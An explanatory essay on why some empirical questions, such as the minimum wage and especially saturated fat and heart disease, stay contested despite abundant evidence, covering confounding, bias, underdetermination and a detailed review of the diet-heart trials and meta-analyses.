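# Scientific questions that stay contested for decades despite abundant evidence

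## What a contested question is and how evidence normally settles one

Scientists expect more observations and better experiments to settle an empirical dispute. Yet a few disputes have lasted for decades in fields with thousands of papers and very large datasets. Nutrition researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether eating less saturated fat prevents heart disease. Economists have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether raising the minimum wage causes low-paid workers to lose their jobs.

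A contested question is an empirical question on which qualified researchers who know the same evidence have held incompatible answers for decades. Because the question must be empirical, disagreements about what is fair don't count. Two people can agree on how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates and still disagree on whether to have one. The disagreement must also be among researchers, because a public controversy can continue while experts agree. For decades cigarette companies promoted the impression that scientists were divided over the safety of smoking, long after the evidence had persuaded most of them that it was harmful. The US National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) lists three features of public controversies over science: values and interests conflict, the public perceives uncertainty, and organised interests are loud enough to make the state of the evidence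 hard to know.

The philosopher Ernan McMullin similarly held that a scientific controversy exists only where substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides, as Vallverdú reports in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005). McMullin separated disputes about facts from disputes about theory, about principles of method, and about mixtures of science with politics or morals. On his account, disputes about facts grow rarer as laboratory experiments become more precise. But researchers cannot study a national diet or a labour market in a laboratory, and disputes about facts in those areas easily turn into disputes about method. Vallverdú objects that McMullin's types seldom occur separately, which seems right for the cases that follow.

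### Confounding

Suppose a school offers tutoring and some pupils take it up. At the end of the year the tutored pupils average 63 points on a test and the others average 60. To know what the tutoring did, one would have to know what the tutored pupils would have scored without it. Say the answer is 62. Then tutoring added 1 point, and the other 2 points of the gap have nothing to do with tutoring:

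observed difference (3) = causal effect (1) + selection bias (2)

Selection bias is the gap that would have separated the two groups even if nobody had received the treatment. The equation is true by arithmetic, since 63 − 60 = (63 − 62) + (62 − 60), but nobody ever observes the 62.

Family income could explain the 2 points. Suppose that, without tutoring, pupils from richer homes average 65 and pupils from poorer homes 55, and that richer homes supply 70 percent of the tutored group but only 50 percent of the untutored one. Even without tutoring, the tutored group would then have averaged 62 and the untutored group 60. Family income here is a confounder, which is a difference between the compared groups, other than the factor under study, that affects the outcome.

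A researcher who has recorded family income can compare pupils with similar incomes. The averages are 66 and 65 among richer pupils and 56 and 55 among poorer pupils, so both comparisons show the true effect of 1 point. This works because the example has one confounder and the researcher measured it. If keen pupils also sign up more often, and nobody recorded keenness, some bias remains. The direction of cause can be uncertain too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of violent video games and playground aggression. The games may make children aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may lead to both, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

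The adjusted estimate therefore depends on an identifying assumption, a claim that must be true for a statistical estimate to equal a causal effect and that the data alone cannot confirm. Here, the assumption is that within each income group, tutored and untutored pupils would have scored alike without tutoring. Test scores cannot confirm this because no one can observe how the tutored pupils would have scored without it.

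A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance, which makes selection bias zero on average. If the head teacher tosses a coin for each pupil, the two groups will have about the same proportion of pupils from richer homes, and will also be similar in keenness, sleep and everything else that nobody recorded. An observational study, in which the researcher does not decide which people or places are exposed, does not guarantee this.

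Random assignment makes groups comparable only on average. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) points out that a random draw can by bad luck put all the fertiliser on the plots under the trees, which makes that experiment no better than a farmer's casual observation. Such luck evens out as a trial grows, but faulty execution doesn't. Leamer imagined a technician whose pocket calculator, meant to supply random numbers, overheats in the sun and so keeps fertiliser off the sunny plots. He thought experiments differed from other evidence in degree, though often to a very large degree.

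### Why more data does not remove bias

Sampling error is the part of an estimate's error that comes from having observed some people and not others. Statisticians measure it by the standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves the standard error. Increasing the sample size does not reduce bias.

The unadjusted comparison has a true effect of 1 point and a bias of 2. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10 and the groups are of equal size, the standard error is 20 divided by the square root of the total number of pupils. A 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the quantity the comparison measures, which is 3 points rather than the true effect of 1.

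| Pupils | Standard error | Interval around an estimate of 3 | Contains the true effect of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | −0.9 to 6.9 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.8 to 4.2 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.96 to 3.04 | No |

The smallest study is too imprecise to be of much use, but it would not mislead a reader. With a million pupils, the interval is less than a tenth of a point wide but two points away from the true value.

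Leamer made the same point with a coin. A room of volunteers measures its width with rulers, and the average comes out at 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but by then the main problem would be the rulers' inaccuracy, and it would make more sense to use a micrometer. He wrote total uncertainty as the sum of sampling uncertainty, which falls as data accumulate, and misspecification uncertainty, which does not. The data hold no information about the size of the bias, so researchers have to judge it on other grounds. This explains much of why contested questions survive. Two competent people can run the same regression on the same data and still disagree because they differ on how large the bias probably is.

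Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from several studies, has the same problem. The usual method weights each study by one over its squared standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. Pooling ten tutoring studies that share the 2-point bias again gives a result of about 3, with a narrower interval. Pooling helps with bias only when the studies' biases are unrelated. Leamer showed that averaging two studies with independent biases of similar size halves the misspecification variance. For this reason, he wanted economists to look for different kinds of evidence, though he admitted that he knew of few good examples.

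Pooled studies may also estimate different quantities. The exact quantity a study is designed to estimate is called its estimand, and it specifies the change being tested, the comparison, the people and the period. One study might estimate how one hour of tutoring a week, compared with none, affects test scores over a year among pupils who asked for it. Another might estimate the effect of five hours a week, compared with a homework club, over a term among pupils whom teachers identified as struggling. Tutoring might raise scores in the first study but not in the second, so the two research teams' headlines could contradict each other even though both teams were right.

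### What a failed prediction refutes

Even a well-run trial of the right estimand leaves room for argument. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing at the start of the twentieth century, observed that a hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the background theory. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not identify which. Duhem's example was Foucault's test of two theories of light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, the wave theory implied that it travels slower, and the result favoured the wave theory. Duhem held that the experiment showed only that the particle theorists' assumptions could not all be true, and that physicists could have rebuilt a particle theory to fit the result. The American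 philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem-Quine problem.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes correct. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and astronomers could not explain Mercury's orbit until Einstein developed general relativity.

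Suppose a randomised trial of tutoring at the school finds no gain. A believer in tutoring can answer that the tutors had no training, that parents in the control group hired their own tutors, or that the test did not cover the material. Any of these might be true, and a new trial could check each of them. Somebody will run that trial if it is quick and cheap, but if it needs thousands of people and many years, the objection can go untested for a generation.

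Some defences of a hypothesis are still better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan accused those who draw radical conclusions from Duhem and Quine of sliding from a weak claim to a much stronger one. A critic can always rescue a hypothesis, but that does not make the rescue reasonable. The encyclopedia also separates cases where the evidence in hand is insufficient from cases where all possible evidence would be. Questions about diets or wages need not belong to the second group. A large enough, well-run trial of diet is conceivable, though it would be hard to carry out.

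### Leamer's complaint

Leamer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, was writing about a problem in his own field. Textbook statistics assumes that the researcher knows in advance which variables belong in the model and what form it takes. In practice, he wrote, economists fit many models, perhaps thousands, and publish the one or the few they like. Each model is part of a specification, which is a complete set of choices about the sample, variables, model and method of inference. If a researcher chooses a model after seeing the results, a 95 percent confidence interval no longer means what it should.

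He demonstrated this on capital punishment, using murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 and a study by his student Walter McManus. An ordinary regression with all the candidate variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables the model had to include and which were optional, and computed the most extreme estimates each could reach. One who insisted only on the punishment variables could get anything from 0.86 to 22.56 murders prevented per execution. Another, who saw murder as a product of poverty and insisted only on the economic variables, could get anything from 25.59 prevented to 12.37 added. Two of the five would find that executions deterred murder whatever they did with the optional variables, while the other three could find that executions either reduced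 or increased it.

Leamer called an inference fragile if minor changes in assumptions can reverse it, and he judged any conclusion about deterrence from these data too fragile to believe. He proposed that researchers report how their conclusions change across the whole range of credible assumptions.

Economists mostly took a different approach. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, a later review of the field's progress since Leamer, Angrist and Pischke wrote that such sensitivity analysis had been useful but had not transformed practice. They credited the transformation to research design, meaning real experiments and natural ones, in which an accident of law or geography, rather than a coin toss, determines who receives the treatment. Good designs do leave less to the analyst's discretion. But a natural experiment depends on the identifying assumption that the accident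 was as good as random, and critics can dispute that instead.

### How disputes end

*Scientific Controversies*, edited by Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), is the standard collection on this subject. Its cases include disputes over the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards and nuclear power. In all of these, ethical, economic and political interests shaped the argument along with the evidence. The book's introduction, *Patterns of controversy and closure* (1987), starts from the common view that facts and rigorous reasoning about them settle scientific disputes, but these cases fit that view badly.

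According to Vallverdú, McMullin distinguished three ways a contested question can end. In a resolution, evidence and argument decide the matter. In a closure, something else does, such as a new law or a court ruling. In an abandonment, the participants drop the question without answering it. Other contributors use "closure" for any ending, and *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) warns that this use hides the difference between settling a question and merely stopping.

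It can be hard to tell whether a controversy ended in resolution or closure. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day could control cancer, but two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Martin and Richards (1995), in a survey of how social scientists study controversies, describe two accounts of what followed. In one, the trials refuted Pauling and the argument continued only out of stubbornness, which would make the ending a resolution. In the other, the Mayo researchers based their trials on their own ideas of how a cancer drug should work, and the profession then denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials, which would make it a closure. Which account one prefers depends largely on whether one accepts the trials' auxiliary assumptions. Two negative randomised trials are still much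 stronger evidence than a complaint about their design, at least for the doses and patients that the trials covered.

Agreement among experts is good evidence for an answer when it came about by resolution, and weaker evidence when it came about in some other way. On a contested question, experts don't agree, so an answer can't be checked against their consensus. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give such a question to an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code over many steps to carry out a task. Developers usually test these agents on problems with a known answer, such as a sum or a program that must pass a set of tests. There is no known answer to whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Another analyst can rerun the agent's code to confirm the arithmetic, but that doesn't test the identifying assumption, so it is unclear what it would mean to verify the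 analysis.

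## Dietary fat and heart disease: what the trials could and could not measure

Saturated fat is the main fat in butter, cheese, fatty meat and coconut oil, and is usually solid at room temperature. Polyunsaturated fat is the main fat in liquid oils such as corn, soybean and safflower oil. According to the diet-heart hypothesis, saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, the cholesterol builds up in the walls of the arteries that supply the heart, and these deposits eventually cause heart attacks. Under the same hypothesis, polyunsaturated fat protects the heart by lowering cholesterol.

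Researchers have tested each half of this chain more successfully than the whole. Feeding experiments lasting a few weeks can show how a diet affects cholesterol, and drug trials can show how lowering cholesterol affects the risk of heart attacks. In *The Soft Science of Dietary Fat* (2001), an attack on low-fat advice, the journalist Gary Taubes granted that both steps had strong support by the 1970s but argued that nobody had proved the whole chain. Cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. A diet could lower cholesterol and still fail to prevent heart attacks if it also did harm in some other way.

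### Keys and the Seven Countries Study

Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, was among the first to blame dietary fat for the heart attacks that were killing many middle-aged American men after the Second World War. By 1952 he was urging Americans to get less than 30 percent of their calories from fat, though he admitted, as Taubes notes, that there was very little direct evidence about diet and human arteries. In the mid-1950s he fed men controlled menus, measured their blood and summarised the results in what nutritionists call the Keys equation. *Linoleic Acid*, a review of research on the main polyunsaturated fat in vegetable oils, gives it as:

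change in blood cholesterol = 2.7 × change in saturated fat − 1.3 × change in polyunsaturated fat

Cholesterol is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and each fat as a percentage of calories. If a man moves 5 percent of his calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat, the equation predicts that his cholesterol will fall by 13.5 + 6.5 = 20 mg/dL.

Keys organised the Seven Countries Study to connect diet with heart disease itself. Starting in 1958, he and his colleagues followed 12,763 men in 16 groups in the United States, Japan, Finland, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece and Yugoslavia. Heart disease was more common in the groups that ate more saturated fat. Average cholesterol and the rate of new heart disease had a correlation of 0.81 across the groups.

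*Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a review critical of official advice, objects that the researchers recorded the diets of fewer than 5 percent of the men and that Keys did not choose the countries at random. The small share of diet records is less of a problem than it sounds, because about thirty men per group are enough to estimate the group's average intake fairly well, as errors in individual records largely cancel out. A greater problem is that comparing group averages gives only 16 data points, however many men were studied. Finnish lumberjacks and Cretan farmers differ in smoking, wealth, sugar and fish intake, and much else, and 16 points are too few to separate the effects of so many confounders.

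A migrant study begun in 1965 compared men of Japanese ancestry in Japan, Honolulu and the San Francisco Bay area, who got about 7, 12 and 14 percent of their calories from saturated fat. Deaths from heart disease were 1.7 times as common in Honolulu as in Japan, and 2.8 times as common in the Bay area as in Japan. Ancestry cannot explain these differences, but the study could not isolate the effect of saturated fat, because other parts of men's lives also changed when they moved to California.

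### Why studies of individuals found so little

Comparing people within one country avoids the differences between countries, but studies that asked people what they ate and then tracked who fell ill produced weak and inconsistent results. Studies in Framingham, Massachusetts, in Tecumseh, Michigan, and in Evans County, Georgia, found no association between diet and either cholesterol or heart disease. One likely reason is that these studies measured diet badly.

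Suppose that men's long-run intake of saturated fat averages 15 percent of calories, with a standard deviation of 3 points between men. On any single day, a man's intake varies around his own average with a standard deviation of 6 points. Suppose also that each extra 5 points of long-run intake causes 10 more heart attacks per 1,000 men. A researcher asks each man what he ate yesterday and relates the answers to later heart attacks. The estimated effect shrinks by a factor called the reliability ratio:

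reliability = variance of true intake ÷ (variance of true intake + variance of error) = 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2

A man who reports 20 percent probably ate more fat than usual that day, and his long-run average is likely nearer 16. Men who appear to be 5 points apart are on average only 1 point apart, so the researcher finds 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 instead of 10.

Recording each man's diet for seven days instead of one cuts the error variance from 36 to about 5.1 and raises the reliability to 0.64, so the estimate becomes 6.4. Recruiting more men doesn't help. Several early studies, including those in Puerto Rico, Honolulu and Tecumseh, recorded a single day.

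This arithmetic assumes that the errors are random. If a man always forgets to mention butter, averaging his reports over a week does not remove the error, and if overweight men forget it more often, the error can create or reverse an association. Confounding also remains, because people who choose to eat less saturated fat may also smoke less. Taubes lists studies in Honolulu, Puerto Rico, Chicago and Framingham among the "trials" that failed to show a benefit from eating less fat. All four were observational, and random error as large as in the example would have hidden most of a real effect. The Chicago study did find fewer coronary deaths among men who ate more polyunsaturated fat.

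### The trial that nobody ran

A randomised trial avoids confounding and does not rely on people remembering what they ate. In 1961 the American Heart Association advised heart attack survivors to change the fats they ate. No randomised trial had yet tested that advice on such patients, according to *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, a study of how reviewers cited the diet trials.

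Planning for a decisive trial had begun the year before and included a two-year pilot study. *Highlights of the recent national diet-heart study* (Brown and Page, 1968) describes the pilot, in which about 2,000 healthy men aged 45 to 54 took part in five cities, along with 400 patients in a Minnesota state hospital. Manufacturers produced hamburgers, frankfurters, dairy products, cakes and margarine in three versions with different fats, and only the managers of the local food centres knew which version a household received. Questionnaires at the end of the first year showed that neither the men nor the staff could guess the diets.

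Both experimental diets lowered cholesterol by 12 to 13 percent in the cities and by 15 to 17 percent in the hospital, compared with 3 percent for the control diet. Adherence was excellent among only a quarter of the men in the cities and poor among another quarter. About two in five participants who finished the first year declined to stay for a second, citing business and social life, the quality of the food and uncooperative wives.

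Even so, Brown and Page recommended a full trial of about 60,000 men, without blinding, because staff could not motivate men whose diets and cholesterol levels they did not know. Time's *To Save the Heart* reported that Page, who chaired the study, had asked for at least 40,000 men for ten years, at a cost of $100 million or more. In 1962 a committee had put the number as high as 100,000.

These numbers are so large because most people do not have a heart attack in any given five years. For a trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

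n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk in the control group and p₂ the risk on the new diet. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, the chance of declaring an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose that 5 percent of the control group have a heart attack within five years, which matches the rate of 10 per 1,000 a year that Brown and Page assumed, and that the diet cuts this by 15 percent, to 4.25 percent. Then:

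n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0407) ÷ 0.0075² ≈ 12,300

About 615 people in the control group and 523 in the diet group would have heart attacks, so the trial would have to detect a difference of 92. If poor adherence halves the effect, p₂ becomes 4.625 percent and the trial needs about 51,000 people per group, or 102,000 in all. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed because the formula divides by the square of the difference in risk.

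The volunteers in the pilot study were also unrepresentative. They were better educated than their neighbours, and only a third of them smoked, compared with more than half of men generally. They had 0.5 heart attacks per 100 people a year, half the rate that Brown and Page assumed for the full trial. This figure is rough because there were only 11 heart attacks, but at that rate, detecting even the 15 percent reduction would require about 25,000 people per group.

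A review panel under Edward Ahrens of Rockefeller University assessed seven proposed trial designs in the National Heart Institute's *Mass field trials of the diet-heart question* (1969). Taubes reports that the panel thought no one knew whether diet affected heart disease, worried that changing the fats people ate might harm other parts of the body, and doubted that anyone could ever run such a trial.

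Two years later the National Heart and Lung Institute's *Arteriosclerosis* (1971), the report of another task force, advised against the trial. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that supports limits on saturated fat, summarises the reasons: the trial would need too many people for too long, they might not keep to their diets, and it would cost between $500 million and more than $1 billion.

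The government paid for smaller studies instead. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial tested a combination of dietary advice, blood-pressure drugs and help to stop smoking in nearly 12,900 high-risk men. It found no reduction in deaths, partly because the control group improved its habits too. Even a success would not have shown which of the three measures had worked. The Lipid Research Clinics trial lowered cholesterol with a drug and reduced heart disease, which supported the link between cholesterol and heart disease but did not test the effect of dietary fat.

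### The trials that researchers did run

Researchers completed several diet trials, mostly in institutions or among people who were already ill. In a hospital, researchers can control what people eat. Heart attacks are also far more common among people who have already had one, so a trial of a few hundred such patients can produce useful data.

In *A Controlled Clinical Trial of a Diet High in Unsaturated Fat*, Dayton, Pearce and colleagues (1969) randomly assigned 846 men in a Los Angeles veterans' home to an ordinary diet or to one in which vegetable oils replaced much of the animal fat. The trial was double-blind and lasted up to eight years. The main outcome, a heart attack or sudden death, occurred in 52 men on the oil diet and 65 on the ordinary one, a difference that chance could explain. Adding strokes and other complications of atherosclerosis brought the totals to 66 and 96, a difference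 that chance would rarely produce. Total deaths were almost equal, at 174 and 177.

The trial's main flaw was that it was too small. By the formula above, reliably detecting a one-fifth reduction at that level of risk takes about 2,000 men per group, nearly five times as many as Dayton and colleagues had. The control group also happened to include more heavy smokers.

The Oslo Diet-Heart Study produced a clearer result from fewer people. It randomly assigned 412 men who had recently had a heart attack to either their usual diet or one with less animal fat and more vegetable oil. According to CSPI, the diet group had 37 percent fewer repeat heart attacks over five years. But the men knew which diet they were on, and the new diet also included more fish and vegetables, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from replacing the fat.

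Researchers in Finland compared diets at two mental hospitals near Helsinki. From 1959 to 1965, one hospital replaced butter and ordinary milk fat with soybean oil and soft margarine while the other served its normal food. The hospitals then swapped diets for six years, so a permanent difference between them would have favoured the modified diet in one period and counted against it in the other. Heart disease among the men was about half as common on the modified diet. The study included thousands of patients but only two hospitals, and nobody randomly assigned individual patients to a diet. Patients also came and went, and any change in drug treatment or smoking at one hospital could have biased the comparison.

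Trials in Sydney and Minnesota suggested the opposite. Between 1966 and 1973, the Sydney Diet Heart Study enrolled 458 men aged 30 to 59 who had recently had a heart attack or another coronary event. About half received advice to replace saturated fat with safflower oil and safflower margarine, and the rest received no specific dietary advice. More men died in the safflower group over a median of 39 months. The trial's main weaknesses were its small size and the uncertain composition of the margarine.

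The Minnesota Coronary Experiment, led by Ivan Frantz and Keys, grew out of the pilot study for the national trial and was the largest test of vegetable oil. From 1968 to 1973, six state mental hospitals and a nursing home served two diets double-blind to 4,393 men and 4,664 women. Frantz published the main results only in 1989, in *Test of effect of lipid lowering by diet on cardiovascular risk*. The control diet supplied 18 percent of calories as saturated fat and 5 percent as polyunsaturated fat, and the corn oil diet supplied 9 and 15 percent. The Keys equation predicts that this difference would lower cholesterol by about 37 mg/dL. The groups ended up 28 mg/dL apart, at 175 on the corn oil diet and 203 on the control diet.

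In the Minnesota trial, heart attacks and sudden deaths occurred at a rate of 27.2 per 1,000 person-years on the corn oil diet and 25.7 on the control diet. Patients spent an average of only 384 days on their assigned diet, so these rates represent roughly 250 events. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 percent fewer events on corn oil to 35 percent more. Even with about 9,000 patients, the trial could not rule out the 15 percent reduction that the national trial would have been designed to detect.

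The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme that also ran hormone trials, tested a different diet on a much larger scale. It randomly assigned nearly 49,000 postmenopausal women to a low-fat diet or their usual one and followed them for about eight years. Scientific American's *Should Epidemiologists Swear Off Diet Trials?* puts the cost of the whole programme at $2 billion and describes adherence to the diet as disappointing. Coronary heart disease was 3 percent less common in the low-fat group, a difference well within the range of chance.

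CSPI objects that the trial aimed mainly to prevent breast cancer and that the women replaced all kinds of fat with carbohydrate. Their saturated fat fell by only about 3 percent of calories, and their LDL cholesterol, the form most closely associated with heart disease, was only about 3.5 mg/dL lower than the control group's. CSPI also cites an analysis of 49 trials, mostly of drugs, in which each 39 mg/dL fall in LDL came with 23 percent fewer heart attacks and similar events. At that rate, a fall of 3.5 mg/dL would prevent about 2 percent of them. The trial's result is therefore about as consistent with the diet-heart hypothesis being true as with it being false.

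### Recovering the Sydney and Minnesota data

For decades the Sydney and Minnesota trials had little influence, partly because their investigators left important results unpublished. The Sydney team had reported total deaths in 1978 but not deaths from heart disease by group. Christopher Ramsden, a physician at the US National Institutes of Health, and his colleagues recovered the original data and published the missing comparison in 2013. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*, a review of dairy research, gives the results:

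| Cause of death | Safflower group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| Coronary heart disease | 16.3% | 10.1% |

In the safflower group, 39 of 221 men died (17.6 percent), compared with 28 of 237 in the control group (11.8 percent). Almost all the excess deaths were from heart disease, which the diet was meant to reduce. But with so few deaths, the true effect could be anything from almost no increase in risk to more than a doubling.

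Ramsden's group then recovered the raw Minnesota data, including unpublished cholesterol measurements and autopsy reports. They also found a 1981 master's thesis by Steven Broste with survival analyses of all the randomised patients and of age and sex groups that the investigators had chosen in advance. The link to the thesis later went out of date, so in 2024 the *BMJ* attached the file to a correction to the Minnesota re-analysis, *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*.

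The 2016 re-analysis covered 9,423 patients, somewhat more than Frantz had reported on. Detailed cholesterol records survived for 2,355 of them, all of whom had spent at least a year on the diets. Cholesterol fell by 31.2 mg/dL on corn oil and 5.0 mg/dL on the control diet, according to *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a paper sceptical of vegetable oils. Corn oil did not reduce deaths. Patients whose cholesterol fell further were more likely to die, with a 22 percent higher risk for each fall of 30 mg/dL. Ramsden's group also recovered 149 autopsy files, which showed signs of a heart attack in 41 percent of the corn oil patients and 22 percent of the controls.

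These findings differ in strength. The comparison of deaths between the two diets is randomised. The link between falling cholesterol and death is observational, because patients were not randomly assigned to larger or smaller falls, and serious illness can itself lower cholesterol. The autopsy comparison rests on about half of the autopsies that the Minnesota team performed, and the surviving files may not be typical.

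### The objections and the replies

Many nutrition researchers do not accept either trial as evidence against the hypothesis. *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease*, a review of what people eat in place of saturated fat, attributes the conflict between the re-analyses and earlier research to flaws in the two trials' methods. The margarine used in the trials has attracted the most criticism. In the 1960s, manufacturers hardened vegetable oil by partial hydrogenation, which produces trans fats. Later research found that trans fats are worse for the heart than saturated fat. If the margarine contained enough trans fat, the trials replaced one harmful fat with another.

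Ramsden and colleagues replied that the control groups ate trans fats too. The Sydney diet restricted ordinary margarines and shortenings, which were major sources of trans fat at the time, and the usual Minnesota hospital food contained partially hydrogenated oils. The experimental diets may therefore have contained less trans fat than the control diets. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side can show that it is right without measurements of trans fat in all four diets.

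Critics also point out that the Minnesota patients' exposure to the diet was brief and interrupted. Dr Stanfield's *The Truth About Saturated Fat and Heart Disease*, a doctor's account for general readers, notes that patients followed the diet only while they were in hospital, for about a year on average, and that the largest age group was under 30. Arterial deposits build up over decades, so a year of corn oil might have little effect at any age and almost none in patients that young.

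Defenders of the re-analysis can reply that the diet did not reduce deaths among patients who stayed at least a year. In the 1989 report, 1,568 patients had followed the diets for more than two years. That answers part of the objection, but two or three years may still be too short. If the drug-trial figure applied and the whole 28 mg/dL difference in cholesterol was LDL, the corn oil diet should eventually have prevented about 17 percent of heart attacks. A benefit that large is barely consistent with the Minnesota results, while a smaller benefit in the first year or two would fit them easily.

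The objection about time makes the Minnesota trial weaker evidence that the diet fails, but it doesn't show that the diet works. It also applies to trials that favored the diet, since the Finnish patients came and went too. The Sydney deaths are harder to explain this way, because a short trial can miss a slow benefit but its length alone doesn't cause harm. Supporters of the hypothesis have to attribute the extra deaths to trans fats or chance, and with 39 deaths against 28, chance remains a serious possibility.

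### What replaces the saturated fat

Someone who stops eating butter but still needs the same number of calories has to eat something else instead. The Women's Health Initiative replaced saturated fat with carbohydrate, and the other five trials replaced it with vegetable oil, so the six trials did not all measure the same effect. Whether eating less saturated fat prevents heart disease is a separate question for each replacement.

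The same ambiguity affects observational studies, where it depends on which nutrient a researcher leaves out of the regression. A typical model holds total calories constant and is:

risk = a + b₁ × polyunsaturated fat + b₂ × monounsaturated fat + b₃ × carbohydrate + b₄ × protein

Because the shares of calories must add up to 100 percent, an extra 1 percent of polyunsaturated fat here must replace 1 percent of saturated fat, the omitted nutrient, so b₁ measures that swap. If the researcher leaves out carbohydrate and enters saturated fat instead, the coefficient on saturated fat measures a swap with carbohydrate.

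Suppose that replacing 5 percent of calories from saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat prevents 10 heart attacks per 1,000 people, while replacing them with white bread and sugar prevents none. One researcher could correctly report from the same data that saturated fat is harmful, and another that it makes no difference, if each compared it with a different replacement.

Observational studies that specify what replaces saturated fat tend to favour vegetable oils. *Saturated Fatty Acids and Cardiovascular Disease* cites a pooled analysis in which getting 5 percent of total calories from linoleic acid instead of saturated fat was associated with 9 percent fewer coronary events and 13 percent fewer coronary deaths. CSPI accepts that replacing saturated fat with refined starch or sugar brings no benefit. The observational estimates rely on what participants said they ate, and people who choose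 vegetable oil may be healthier in other ways.

Even "polyunsaturated fat" can refer to different replacements for saturated fat. The polyunsaturated fat in corn and safflower oil is almost all omega-6, chiefly linoleic acid. Soybean oil and fish also contain omega-3 fats, which have a different chemical structure and different effects on blood clotting.

| Trial | Main replacement for saturated fat | Result on the new diet |
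|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Veterans | Mixed vegetable oils | Fewer heart attacks, within chance; fewer arterial complications overall |
| Oslo | Vegetable oil, with more fish | 37 percent fewer repeat heart attacks |
| Finnish hospitals | Soybean oil | About half as much heart disease in men |
| Sydney | Safflower oil and margarine | More deaths |
| Minnesota | Corn oil and margarine | No clear difference in heart attacks or sudden deaths |
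| Women's Health Initiative | Carbohydrate | No clear difference |

Ramsden and colleagues argued from this pattern that omega-6 oils alone may not protect the heart, and that omega-3 fats may have produced the benefit in other trials. Supporters of vegetable oil can answer that the pooled observational estimates concern linoleic acid itself, and that only the two omega-6 trials involve the disputed margarine. The trials differ in patients, length and blinding as well as oils, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the oil.

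## Dietary fat and heart disease: why reviews of the same trials disagree

Because the diet trials gave mixed results, researchers have tried to settle the question by pooling them. In a systematic review, they collect every study that meets stated rules, and they often combine the results in a meta-analysis. Four reviews have shaped the recent argument. *Dietary Fats and Cardiovascular Disease* (Sacks, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 2017) set out the position of the American Heart Association (AHA). In 2020 Hooper and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* (Yamada, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) found no significant benefit. Nine months later, *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) reported separate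 conclusions for people at low and high risk.

The results below are risk ratios, the risk on the new diet divided by the risk on the control diet. A ratio of 0.71 means 29 percent fewer events.

| Review | Trials | Participants | Outcome | Risk ratio (95 percent interval) | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks and colleagues | 4 | About 2,900 | Each trial's main coronary outcome | 0.71 (0.61–0.83) | Replacing saturated with unsaturated fat will reduce cardiovascular disease |
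| Hooper and colleagues | 15 | 56,675 | Combined cardiovascular events | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | Eating less saturated fat for at least two years reduces events but not deaths |
| Yamada and colleagues | 9 | 13,532 | Cardiovascular death | 0.94 (0.75–1.19) | The trials do not support advice to cut saturated fat |
| Steen and colleagues | 17 | 66,337 | Nonfatal heart attack, among others | 0.86 (0.70–1.06) | Little or no benefit over five years at low risk, possibly an important one at high risk |

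Three of the four reviews differ less than their conclusions suggest. For heart attacks, Yamada and colleagues calculated a ratio of 0.85, and Steen's was 0.86. Both are close to Hooper's 0.83 for combined events. But of the three, only Hooper's result is statistically significant, because its interval ends just below 1 and the other two end just above it.

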